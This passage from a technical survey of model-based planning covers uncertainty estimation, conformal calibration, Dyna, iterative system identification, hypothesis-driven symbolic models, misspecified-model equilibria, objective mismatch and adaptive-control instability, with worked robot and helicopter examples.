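If the estimator trusts a bad transition, it can ruin a plan, but distrusting a good one often does no harm, since the planner only needs enough reliable transitions to reach the goal. LaGrassa and colleagues therefore put more weight on keeping the estimator from trusting bad transitions. High overall accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the planner can reach the goal. In one comparison, an estimator trained on randomly chosen actions classified individual transitions well, but the planner never found a route to the goal because the data contained too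 few transitions relevant to the task.

This kind of estimator needs examples of failure, so the robot has to spill some water first. If the state omits something that affects the outcome, its effect looks like noise, and the estimator may distrust more transitions than necessary. Gaussian processes also don't scale directly to states with many dimensions, such as camera images.

### Calibrating a threshold

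Disagreement and estimated deviation are both scores, and a system still has to decide how large a score is acceptable. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from data, and its guarantee doesn't require an accurate model or normally distributed errors. In the most common version, engineers set aside $n$ transitions that they didn't use for training, compute the model's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest error, where

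$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 calibration errors and 95 percent coverage, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest error, or the fifth largest. If that error is 8 cm, the system can predict that the robot will end its next move within 8 cm of the predicted position, with at least a 95 percent chance of being right.

This holds because, if nothing distinguishes the error on the next move from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. For 95 percent coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration errors. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and there is no finite threshold.

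The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. A planner can break this assumption in two ways.

The first is by selecting plans. In the earlier example of 10 equally good plans with independent, standard normal errors, there is a 95 percent chance that the model overrates a given plan by less than 1.64. But the planner picks the most overrated plan, so its error is below 1.64 only if all 10 errors are. The chance of that is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. With 100 plans, it is 0.6 percent.

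The second way is by going to new states. Suppose 95 of the 99 calibration moves were on dry floor, where the model's error is zero, and four were on ice, where it is one cell. The 95th smallest error is then zero, so the system treats every prediction as exact, which is right for about 96 percent of the calibration moves. But a robot stuck between cells 3 and 5 makes every move on ice, so all its predictions are wrong. Even without a planner, 95 percent coverage is guaranteed only on average over all moves, not for moves on ice alone.

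If each step of a long, 20-step plan has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its threshold, the chance that at least one does could in principle be as high as 100 percent. One solution is to calibrate on the largest error in each whole trajectory. This allows for dependence between steps, but it gives only one calibration error per trajectory.

Conformal prediction also works with scores other than the raw error. For example, a system can divide each error by the ensemble's disagreement before sorting. The margin is then wide where the members disagree and narrow where they agree, which keeps the ensemble's ranking of predictions while correcting the scale. Singh tried a related correction, though without claiming the conformal guarantee, that rescales the disagreement separately for each number of steps ahead. With scale factors fitted to nine recorded episodes, the expected share of errors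 on the tenth fell within one standard deviation, but not within two. Large errors, which often matter most for safety, were still more common than the rescaled disagreement implied.

### Uncertainty and danger

Even an accurate estimate of the model's error may not give a planner the information it needs. In the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether avoiding uncertain predictions makes a robot safer. The simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It used lidar to measure the distance to nearby objects along 32 beams. For each decision, the planner sampled 50 sequences of 10 actions and minimised the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term.

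Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the risk term. The first version used the model's uncertainty, measured by disagreement between predictions. The second used a small neural network trained on about 50,000 examples from past runs to predict collisions. The third used the time until the planned path would come too close to an obstacle, and the fourth used the shortest lidar distance along the path. The table shows the percentage of the 200 runs for each combination that ended in a collision. The starting positions and obstacle layouts were the same in every condition.

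| Weight on the risk term | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Penalising uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent, while the collision predictor cut it to 14 percent and the lidar signal cut it to 1 percent. Wang's explanation is that uncertainty about the next state is different from being close to harm. A model may be confident that the robot will hit a wall, or unsure exactly where it will end up in an open space where any of the likely positions is safe. A penalty on uncertainty can push the robot out of that open space and into a narrow corridor, where its movements are more predictable but obstacles are closer.

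Over about 50,000 visited states, uncertainty had a weak positive correlation with closeness to obstacles, at 0.108. The correlation was negative only near moving obstacles, at −0.06, because their movement is easy to predict once the robot has seen them. Wang therefore overstates the measurements by describing uncertainty and closeness as anti-correlated. Wang reports no statistical test of the rise from 26 to 34 percent. With 200 runs, each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 7 percentage points, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The difference between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor is much clearer, with a reported $p$-value below 0.0001.

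The lidar signal had an advantage because a collision is defined by distance. Most other dangers are harder to measure. The collision predictor is easier to transfer to other tasks, but it needs a record of past collisions, which are easy to produce in a simulator but expensive on a real robot.

Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything relevant and a small change of course can turn a safe path into a crash. According to Wang, uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the state is fully observed and the dynamics are smooth. The experiments also didn't cover robots that rely on camera images. For the settings the claim covers, Wang recommends checking any risk signal against recorded failures before using it. The check measures how often the signal is higher for a collision than for a safe state, and chance is 50 percent. Uncertainty scored 60 percent,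 below Wang's suggested minimum of 65, and the collision predictor scored 97.

### Prediction error and failed plans

The size of a model's error is also a poor guide to how well a planner will do with that model. Wang compared three single models whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two, and the planner earned statistically equivalent rewards with all of them. This may be partly because a planner only has to rank its options correctly. If a model underestimates the reward of every plan by 5, the ranking stays the same and the planner still makes the right choice.

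In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used an open-source platform to test world models on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. With one model, LeWorldModel, the planner succeeded in 94 percent of trials when the starting points and goals came from expert recordings like those used in training. Success fell to about 51 percent when they came from recordings of random actions, and to 6 percent when the background colour was also changed.

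Maes and colleagues then compared prediction errors for successful and failed plans. Errors generally grew as conditions moved further from the training data. But within each set of conditions, with 256 trials per set, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A residual test could therefore have detected that conditions had changed, but would have been poor at identifying which plans would fail. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs drive the failures more than the size of the prediction error does. Averaging errors over a trajectory may also hide a single error at a critical moment, such as when the robot first touches the block.

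The background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so those failures probably come from how the model processes the image. A residual test can miss this kind of fault in a latent model. The system computes the predicted and observed latent states from images, using the same encoder to compress them. If the encoder makes the same error on both images, the two states can still match.

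## Updating the model and planning again

A system that updates its model goes through the same loop whether the model is a table of recorded moves, a set of equations or a neural network:

1. Plan with the current model and take the first action, or the first few.
2. Record the state, the action and the state that followed.
3. Refit the model to the record.
4. Return to step 1, starting from the current state.

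Plain replanning leaves out steps 2 and 3.

### Dyna

Dyna was an early system built around this loop. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) describes it as a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it.

In the version called Dyna-Q, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. After a real move from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts the estimate towards what it has just seen. Written with costs, as on the grid, the rule is

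$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[c(s,a) + \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. The system also stores the move in its model. Before the next move, it picks several moves it has made before, looks up where the model predicts they lead, and applies the same rule to those predictions. A robot that has slipped once can therefore rehearse the slip many times without going back onto the ice.

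Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, stresses that planning in Dyna is incremental and never comes between perceiving and acting. The robot can always move at once, using its current estimates, but its plan can lag behind its model. Once the robot has recorded that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 5, rehearsing that move changes the estimate for cell 3. The estimate for cell 2 changes only when the robot next rehearses a move from cell 2, and the estimate for cell 1 later still. A planner that solves the whole problem from scratch avoids this lag, but on a large problem it may not finish between moves.

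Sutton also reports that Dyna-Q is easy to adapt to changing environments. Some changes are harder to notice than others, though. If a new patch of ice appears on the robot's route, the robot slips and corrects its model. But if the old patch melts, a robot that has learned the detour never goes back to find out, so its model stays wrong. To notice that the ice has melted, it has to make some moves that aren't in its current plan.

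### What the system changes

The smallest update changes one entry in a table. The robot records where moving right from cell 3 leads and keeps every other prediction. If outcomes are random, the entry is a count of how often each outcome has occurred. With enough data a table can represent any finite MDP, but one entry carries no information about another, so the robot needed a second slip to learn about cell 5. Tables also grow quickly. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states.

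Control engineers usually change fewer numbers. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define *system identification* as building a model from observations that is useful for designing a controller. In a simple case, the engineer writes down equations with a few unknown physical quantities and finds the values that fit the data best. Take the arm that gets stuck because its model treats a heavy object as light. If a net force $F$ gives the object an acceleration $a$, the least-squares estimate of its mass from several noisy measurements is

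$$\hat m = \frac{\sum F a}{\sum a^2}.$$

A net force of 6 newtons that produces an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared implies a mass of 3 kilograms. If the model's mass was wrong, this estimate corrects its predictions for every posture, including those the arm has never tried. But if a stiff joint slowed the arm, the new mass makes predictions worse in every posture where the joint moves freely.

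A third option is to keep the original model $f_0$ and learn a correction $g$, so that the prediction becomes $f_0(s,a) + g(s,a)$. Ross and Bagnell do this for a simulated helicopter that has to hover. If $\Delta x$ is the helicopter's distance from the hover state and $\Delta u$ the change in its controls, the corrected model is

$$\Delta x_{t+1} = (A + A')\,\Delta x_t + (B + B')\,\Delta u_t,$$

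where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and the system learns the offsets $A'$ and $B'$. With 21 state variables and four controls, that makes 525 numbers. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so where the data are uninformative the model stays close to the original. The penalty gets weaker as data accumulate.

Some errors need correcting within a fraction of a second, such as the push of a gust on a drone. A system can do this if it has only a few numbers to adjust in flight. Engineers can fix the general form of the correction beforehand, for example by training a network on flights in many winds, and leave only a handful of coefficients open. Suppose a single coefficient $\theta$ stands for the push of the wind and the drone measures that push, with some noise, 50 times a second. After each measurement $y$ it sets

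$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(y - \theta).$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, only 11 percent of the initial error remains after ten measurements (a fifth of a second), but the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation one third that of the measurement noise. With $\eta = 0.05$, the fluctuation is half as large, but 60 percent of the initial error remains after ten measurements, so no single setting is best for both steady wind and gusts.

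Retraining a whole neural network is the most flexible kind of update. It can fix errors that nobody anticipated, but it usually needs much more data, and it can change predictions that were already right.

A symbolic model consists of rules, and a new rule can cover many cases. After its first slip, the robot could add the rule that a sideways move on ice covers two cells. It would then predict that moving left from cell 5 leads back to cell 3, so from cell 5 it would go down, left and up. It would reach the charger after six moves in total, one fewer than with a table. But the same slip fits the rule that every move right from the third column covers two cells, which is false in cell 8. An update that covers more cases reduces the data the robot needs if the update is right, but makes the model wrong in more cases if it isn't.

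### Whose data the model is fitted to

Learned models are least reliable away from their training data, so it matters where the data come from. In Ross and Bagnell's helicopter example, a model fitted to an expert's flights is accurate near the expert's path, but the planner's policy drifts away from it.

They measure the mismatch with a ratio. Let $\nu$ be the *exploration distribution*, meaning how often each pair of state and action appears in the exploration data. Let $D_\pi$ be how often policy $\pi$ produces each pair, with later steps discounted. Then

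$$c(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

If a policy spends 10 percent of its time on a transition that makes up 2 percent of the data, the ratio for that transition is 5, and $c(\pi)$ is the largest such ratio. If the policy uses a transition that never appears in the data, $c(\pi)$ is infinite.

For a system that collects its data once, fits a model and plans, Ross and Bagnell prove a bound on how much worse the resulting policy can be than any other policy. The bound grows with the ratio for the planner's own policy. Nobody knows that policy when collecting the data, and it is likely to have a high ratio because planners tend to favour regions with little data. The safest choice may be to try every action in every state equally often, which keeps the ratio from exceeding the number of state-action pairs. This limit is 40 on the grid, which has ten cells and four moves, but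 it is too high to be useful on a large problem.

Their remedy is to collect data again after each round of planning. The method adapts DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm for learning to imitate an expert. It starts from an initial guess at the model and plans with it. For each new sample it then does one of two things, with equal probability:

- It draws a state and an action from the exploration distribution and observes what follows.
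- It runs the current policy from an ordinary starting state, stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keeps the last transition.

The system adds the samples to the data it has already collected, finds the model that best fits all of it, plans with that model, and starts the next round. The random stopping makes early steps more common in the data than late ones, in the same proportion as discounting weights them.

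### What the guarantee says

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted cost of a policy in the real world, $\hat\pi$ the best policy from all the rounds, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. In slightly simplified notation, Ross and Bagnell prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + c(\pi')\,\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\left(\varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{regret}}\right).$$

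- $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ looks than the planner's own policies inside the learned models, on average over the rounds. It is zero or less if the planner always finds the best policy for its model.
- $c(\pi')$ is the mismatch ratio from above, but for the policy used as a comparison. It is small if the exploration data cover the places where good policies go.
- $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a single step. The fraction turns errors in single transitions into errors in total cost, with the effective horizon squared as in the simulation lemma.
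- $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the lowest average error that any one model in the class achieves on the data from all rounds. Ross and Bagnell measure it by the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the share of probability in the wrong place.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is how much worse the successive models did than that best single model, when each is scored on data collected with its own policy. With a suitable fitting method it shrinks towards zero, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds.

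The ratio for the planner's own policy has disappeared because the planner can prefer a bad policy to $\pi'$ only if the model underestimates the cost of the bad policy or overestimates the cost of $\pi'$. The underestimate depends on the model's errors where the current policy goes, and half of the new data come from there. The overestimate depends on the model's errors where $\pi'$ goes, which are at most $c(\pi')$ times its errors on the exploration data, the other half. A model with a low average error on both halves therefore can't be far wrong about the cost of either policy.

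The guarantee doesn't require the true dynamics to be in the model class, which is what "agnostic" means in the title. This is the main advance over earlier results, which assumed that some setting of the parameters was exactly right. Misspecification still weakens the guarantee through $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, which stays above zero however much data the system collects.

The bound can still be loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs between 0 and 1, the fraction equals 90. If $c(\pi') = 5$ and the best model misplaces an average of 0.1 percent of the probability, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{model}} = 0.002$, the policy may cost up to 0.9 more than $\pi'$, where the maximum total cost is 10. At 1 percent, the bound on the extra cost rises to 9. However, the error is averaged over the transitions in the data, whereas the simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere. A model can therefore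 be very inaccurate in part of the state space with little effect on the result, as long as the exploration data and the planner's policies rarely go there.

The system can't measure the $L_1$ distance directly, because it sees individual outcomes, not the true probabilities. In practice it maximises the likelihood of the observed transitions, which minimises a different error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The $L_1$ distance is at most the square root of twice that divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees only an $L_1$ distance of 0.2 or less.

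Ross and Bagnell also point out that after enough rounds, with good planning and exploration data, either the system has found a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data. In the second case, the engineer knows that the model class has to change. If the system fits its model only once, however, it can end up with a low training error and a bad policy, and the engineer can't tell from the training error that anything is wrong.

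### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on two manoeuvres in the helicopter simulator: hovering and a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per round. In one version of this task, a delay in the controls had effects that the model could not represent. The funnel task used 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds.

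The experiments used three sources of exploration data: random variations around the desired path, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same controller with noise added to its controls. The iterative method eventually did well with all three in every test. Fitting the model to exploration data alone gave good hovering with only one of the three sources, both with and without the delay.

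The method also outperformed the expert at hovering, even though the expert controller came from the true dynamics. The expert used a linear approximation that is accurate close to the hover state, but strong noise kept pushing the helicopter further away. The learned model was also linear, but the method had fitted it to the states the helicopter visited. So when no model in the class is exactly right, the best one depends on which states the policy visits.

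A 2005 method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration data in later rounds. As the planner's own data accumulate, the exploration data become a small share of the total, and a model that can't fit all the data will fit them poorly. Ross and Bagnell therefore keep the two kinds of data in equal proportion.

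All of this took place in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. In each round the system has to run a policy that may still be bad. During training for the hover test, Ross and Bagnell ended a flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far, reasoning that a real one would need to be rescued at that point. Resetting the system to a chosen state is also easy in a simulator but often impossible outside it, although collecting data from an expert's flights doesn't require such resets.

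### Retraining a neural world model

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a world model that works from camera images. They kept the image encoder fixed and retrained only the network that predicts the next latent state.

Their planner starts from a random sequence of five actions and runs it through the model. It calculates which small changes to the actions would bring the predicted states closer to the goal, makes those changes, and repeats this 100 times. After taking one action, it plans again. This is much faster than the usual alternative, the cross-entropy method. In their tests, that method sampled 300 action sequences, kept the best 30, sampled new ones around those, and repeated this 30 times.

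The faster planner also exploits the model's errors more. Agrawal and colleagues compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted after a plan with the true distance. On 50 test cases in a maze, the gap between the two grew as the gradient-based planner refined its plans, while the cross-entropy method had almost no gap.

To close the gap, they had the planner propose actions for the start and end points of recorded trajectories, ran those actions in the true simulator, and retrained the model on the results. They call this *online world modelling*. They tested it on pushing a T-shaped block (PushT, 6,000 new trajectories), steering a ball through a maze (PointMaze, 500), and moving between two rooms through a door (Wall, 1,920). The table shows the percentage of 50 trials that succeeded.

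| Model | Planner | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradient-based | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Retrained on the planner's trajectories | Gradient-based | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Adversarially trained | Gradient-based | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Original | Cross-entropy | 92 | 92 | 82 |

Retraining helped in the maze but did not change the scores on the other two tasks. With 50 trials, each of the lower rates has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so there could still have been a modest gain or loss. But retraining also did not reduce the gap between predicted and true distance, which suggests that the planner kept finding new errors to exploit.

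Adversarial training did much better, and it needed no new data. For each recorded transition, the system finds the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original next state from the changed inputs. The model's output then changes less abruptly as the actions change. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the predicted distance to the goal for many variations of a plan. The original model produced a jagged surface with many false low points. Retraining on the planner's trajectories left it about as jagged, while adversarial training smoothed it. However, a slightly different action really does lead to a slightly different state, so the training targets are slightly wrong, and in their tests large changes to the latent state could make planning much worse.

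Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a lack of data wasn't the main problem and that more data and computing power alone won't make this type of planner work. The first claim is plausible because the cross-entropy method succeeded 92 percent of the time on PushT with the original model, so the failures depended on how the planner used the model. The second claim goes further than the evidence, because they report only one amount of retraining per task. Their pseudocode also retrains the model only on the planner's trajectories, without the equal share of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell consider crucial, and it is unknown whether including that data would have helped.

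### Adding rules to an incomplete model

Household robots often plan with symbolic models. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can take it, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. To pick up a cup, for example, the robot must be next to the cup with an empty gripper, and afterwards it is holding the cup. These models are often incomplete rather than inaccurate. If the model has no entry for the cup, or no rule for what a particular switch does, the planner finds no plan.

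Language models can fill such gaps with reasonable guesses. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites systems in which language models write planning rules from demonstrations, infer missing preconditions and effects, or build the planning model as a program. When the planning model is a program, every recorded transition can serve as a test, and the language model can revise the code until it passes them all. A program that passes may still be wrong, because different programs can pass the same tests, just as one slip on the grid fits two different rules.

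According to Xiao and colleagues, such systems usually treat the generated knowledge as correct, or revise it only when an action fails. Neither approach catches errors that cause no failure. Suppose the robot has to put the remote control with a red button into a cabinet, and it wrongly guesses that this is the remote on the sofa. It can pick up that remote and put it in the cabinet, with every step going as predicted.

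The HUME system adds each guess to the model as a hypothesis that may be true, false or unknown. A hypothesis can concern whether an object exists in some place, what attributes it has, or what an action does. Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it, such as holding the remote to look for a red button. The planner can schedule this check like any other action. Actions that involve an object with an unchecked hypothesis carry a penalty of 10 instead of 1, so the planner tends to check first. This is a mild form of the penalised model, except that the robot can remove the extra penalty by checking the hypothesis.

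The planner assumes that every check will succeed, since a plan that relies on a false hypothesis can't reach the goal. If a check fails, the robot records the hypothesis as false, asks the language model for new ones, and plans again. In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It assumed that each button press would add 10 seconds, but saw after a press that the time had gone up by only 5, so it corrected the rule and reached 40. Its original plan of four presses from zero would have stopped at 20 seconds.

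Xiao and colleagues compared six approaches, pairing each of two planners with three ways of handling missing knowledge. One planner was a conventional search algorithm, and the other was a language model that proposed the actions. The tests covered a simulated block world with machines whose effects the robot had to discover, eight errands in simulated houses, and five errands in a real home. The table shows success rates in percent.

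| Planner | Missing knowledge | Block world | Simulated houses | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Not added | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Language model | Added as fact | 36 | 49 | 27 |
| Language model | Added as hypotheses | 69 | 57 | 87 |
| Search | Not added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | Added as fact | 42 | 65 | 27 |
| Search | Added as hypotheses | 87 | 82 | 93 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the goals involve things that the initial model doesn't contain. Comparing guesses added as facts with guesses added as hypotheses is more useful. Treating them as hypotheses raised the success rate with both planners in all three settings, most of all in the real home, where the robot had to find the right object among several similar ones.

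Checking takes extra steps. In the simulated houses, a second measure, which gives less credit for success by a roundabout route, rose less than the success rate. With the search planner, it rose from 0.50 to 0.58, while the success rate rose from 65 to 82 percent.

The real-home figures come from only 15 trials per approach, so 93 percent means 14 successes. They also measure planning more than overall reliability, because Xiao and colleagues repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand when the robot dropped something. Every approach used GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025, so the results for the language-model planner may not hold for newer models.

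HUME also works only if the task is possible, the instruction names the missing objects and attributes, and the language model proposes the right hypothesis within a limited number of attempts. The robot can't weigh a likely guess against an unlikely one, because it treats both as unknown. Most of HUME's failures came from the checks. In one case, the vision model identified the fish burger the robot was holding as chicken. HUME added this to the planning model as a fact, and the robot went on with the wrong burger.

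## When updating fails

A system can measure everything accurately, fit its model correctly and still not end up with a good plan.

### Wrong models that fit their own data

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed $x$. A trip at that speed is worth $12x - x^2$ to the robot's owner and, because of drag, uses $x^2$ units of energy. Subtracting the energy used leaves $12x - 2x^2$, which is highest at a speed of 3, where it equals 18. But the robot models energy use as $\theta x$, a straight line through zero, and can adjust only the slope $\theta$.

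If $\theta$ starts at 2, the robot calculates that the best speed is $(12-\theta)/2 = 5$. At that speed it uses 25 units, so the best-fitting slope is 5, which makes 3.5 look best. The next fit gives a speed of 4.25, and each further round halves the distance to 4. At a speed of 4, the robot uses 16 units, as the model predicts with $\theta = 4$, and the calculated best speed is again 4. The robot stays there and earns 16. Every residual is zero, so more trips at this speed can't reveal the error.

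The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general account of such resting points. For a single decision maker, let $\sigma(x)$ be how often it takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ the true distribution of the outcome $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the model's prediction. The misfit of the model is

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right],$$

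which is the KL divergence averaged over the decision maker's own actions. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the behaviour $\sigma$ is optimal given the decision maker's beliefs, and those beliefs include only values of $\theta$ that minimise $K$ for that behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, under some technical conditions. They also prove that if the behaviour of learners who update by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

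A planner that keeps updating a wrong model may never settle on a single action. In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that average sales at price $x$ are $a - bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. These ranges exclude the true values, which are 42 and 4. While the seller charges 2, the best fit is $40 - 3x$, which predicts sales of 10 and earnings of 100 at the high price. If it then charges 10 and refits to the new sales, the low price looks better again. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 one time in 36.

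Trying more actions isn't enough to fix a misspecified model. If the robot alternated between speeds of 2 and 6, the least-squares slope would be 5.6. The model would then predict 11.2 units at speed 2, where the true value is 4, and 33.6 at speed 6, where it is 36. The engineer could at least see from the residuals that a straight line through zero is the wrong shape.

The direct remedy is to use a richer class of models, and adding an $x^2$ term would make the robot's model exact. But it can be enough to let the line miss zero, if the robot's speed also varies slightly from trip to trip. The fitted slope then matches the slope of the true curve near the robot's usual speed, and the robot settles at 3, the best speed. The model is still wrong elsewhere. At a speed of 6, it predicts 27 units, but the true value is 36.

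Esponda and Pouzo find the same contrast with a progressive income tax. A worker who assumes that tax is proportional to income works too much, because they mistake their average tax rate for the rate on the next unit of income, which is higher. A worker who fits a line with an intercept is also wrong about the tax schedule as a whole, but works the right amount.

### Accurate predictions, poor decisions

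Systems usually fit their models to make accurate predictions, then use them to choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. A perfect model would eliminate the mismatch, but a limited model must make some errors, and ordinary training doesn't account for which errors matter for the task.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image-prediction model that uses its limited capacity for the background instead of a small moving object. Suppose an image has 4,096 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a ball covers 4 of them. Leaving the ball out of the prediction adds at most 4 to the total squared error. Reducing the squared error by 0.01 on every background pixel lowers the total by about 41. If the model can't both include the ball and improve the background,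 training will lead it to omit the ball, even if a robot's task is to catch it.

One response is to judge predictions by their effect on the planner's values. Vemula, in *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them*, the slides for his doctoral defence, describes a method of this kind that A. M. Farahmand published in 2018. For each transition, the error to minimise is

$$\left(\sum_{s'} \left[\hat P(s,a,s') - P(s,a,s')\right] V(s')\right)^2,$$

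where $V$ is the planner's estimate of the value of each state. The system doesn't know the right $V$ in advance, so it alternates between fitting the model and improving $V$.

On the icy grid, moving right from cell 3 takes the robot to cell 5, which is three moves from the charger in cell 4. The original model predicts cell 4, which is only one cell off, but its value is off by 3. A model that predicts the robot will stay in cell 3 is two cells off, but its value is correct because cell 3 is also three moves from the charger. The second model predicts the robot's position less accurately but gives the planner the right value for the move.

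Two models are *value-equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always predict the same expected value after a step, even when they predict different states. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a well-known application of this idea, uses a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves instead of future board positions. The disadvantage is that the model depends on the task. If somebody moves the charger to cell 5, a planner using a model that predicts the robot will stay in cell 3 will miss the shortcut.

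Vemula's own method, Task-Aware Online Model Search (TOMS), goes further and scores each model by the plan it leads to. If $\pi_\theta$ is the planner's policy for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ is the policy's cost in the real world, TOMS looks for

$$\min_\theta J(\pi_\theta).$$

The robot doesn't know the true dynamics, so it has to estimate this cost from the transitions it has recorded. Where it has no record, it uses an optimistic model, which makes the task look at least as easy as it is. An untested plan therefore tends to look good enough to try, and if it fails, the new data raise the plan's estimated cost. TOMS searches over $\theta$ by trial and error because it can't compute how the real cost changes with $\theta$.

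TOMS is guaranteed to reach the goal if at least one model in the class leads to a policy that can do so, even if that model predicts poorly. The guarantee assumes that TOMS has unlimited computation and reuses recorded transitions only for exact matches.

Vemula tested TOMS on a simulated car climbing a hill with a rock that slows it down. The model class had two parameters for the shape of the hill and none for the rock, so no model in the class was correct. According to his thesis, *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees on Task Completeness* (2022), TOMS outperformed methods that maximise the likelihood of the data or depend on a broad dataset collected in advance, in a setting where the robot learns as it acts and can't start over. The search covered only two parameters, which is far easier than searching over the millions in a neural network.

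For larger models, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's predictions. The model learns to make predictions that the classifier can't tell from real transitions, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. These results support the method less strongly than the theory might suggest, because removing the mismatch didn't improve performance in general.

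Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the proposed solutions and still considered it an open question how best to learn a model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable in a single fixed task but becomes critical when the environment changes. Such changes are also a problem for models fitted to one task's values, which may leave out details that matter only after the change.

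### When adaptation becomes unstable

A controller that adjusts itself changes the behaviour it is learning from. Around 1980, control theorists proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable if the model had the right form. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed that small, fast effects missing from the model could make such controllers unstable.

In their best-known counterexample, the model has an output $y$ that responds to the control $u$ with a lag of about a second:

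$$\dot y = -y + 2u.$$

The real system has two additional lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. Suppose the controller is meant to hold the output $y$ at zero and sets $u = -ky$, where the *gain* $k$ is how strongly it reacts to an error. In the model, a higher gain always brings $y$ back to zero faster. In the real system, the extra lags delay each correction. When the gain is above about 17, this delay makes $y$ swing back and forth about two and a half times a second, with each swing larger than the last.

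An adaptive controller can reach that gain by itself. Rohrs and colleagues used controllers that followed a command and adjusted two gains, but a simpler rule shows the mechanism:

$$\dot k = \gamma y^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the speed of adaptation. The rule raises the gain whenever there is an error and stops when the error is zero. A small vibration that keeps $y^2$ at an average of 0.01 means that the error never stays at zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the gain rises from 5 to 17 in about 20 minutes. Until then, the controller appears to work well.

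The standard remedies limit what the controller learns from small errors:

- A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small. If the vibration never pushes $y$ beyond 0.15, a dead zone of 0.2 stops the drift, but the controller also stops learning from real errors smaller than 0.2.
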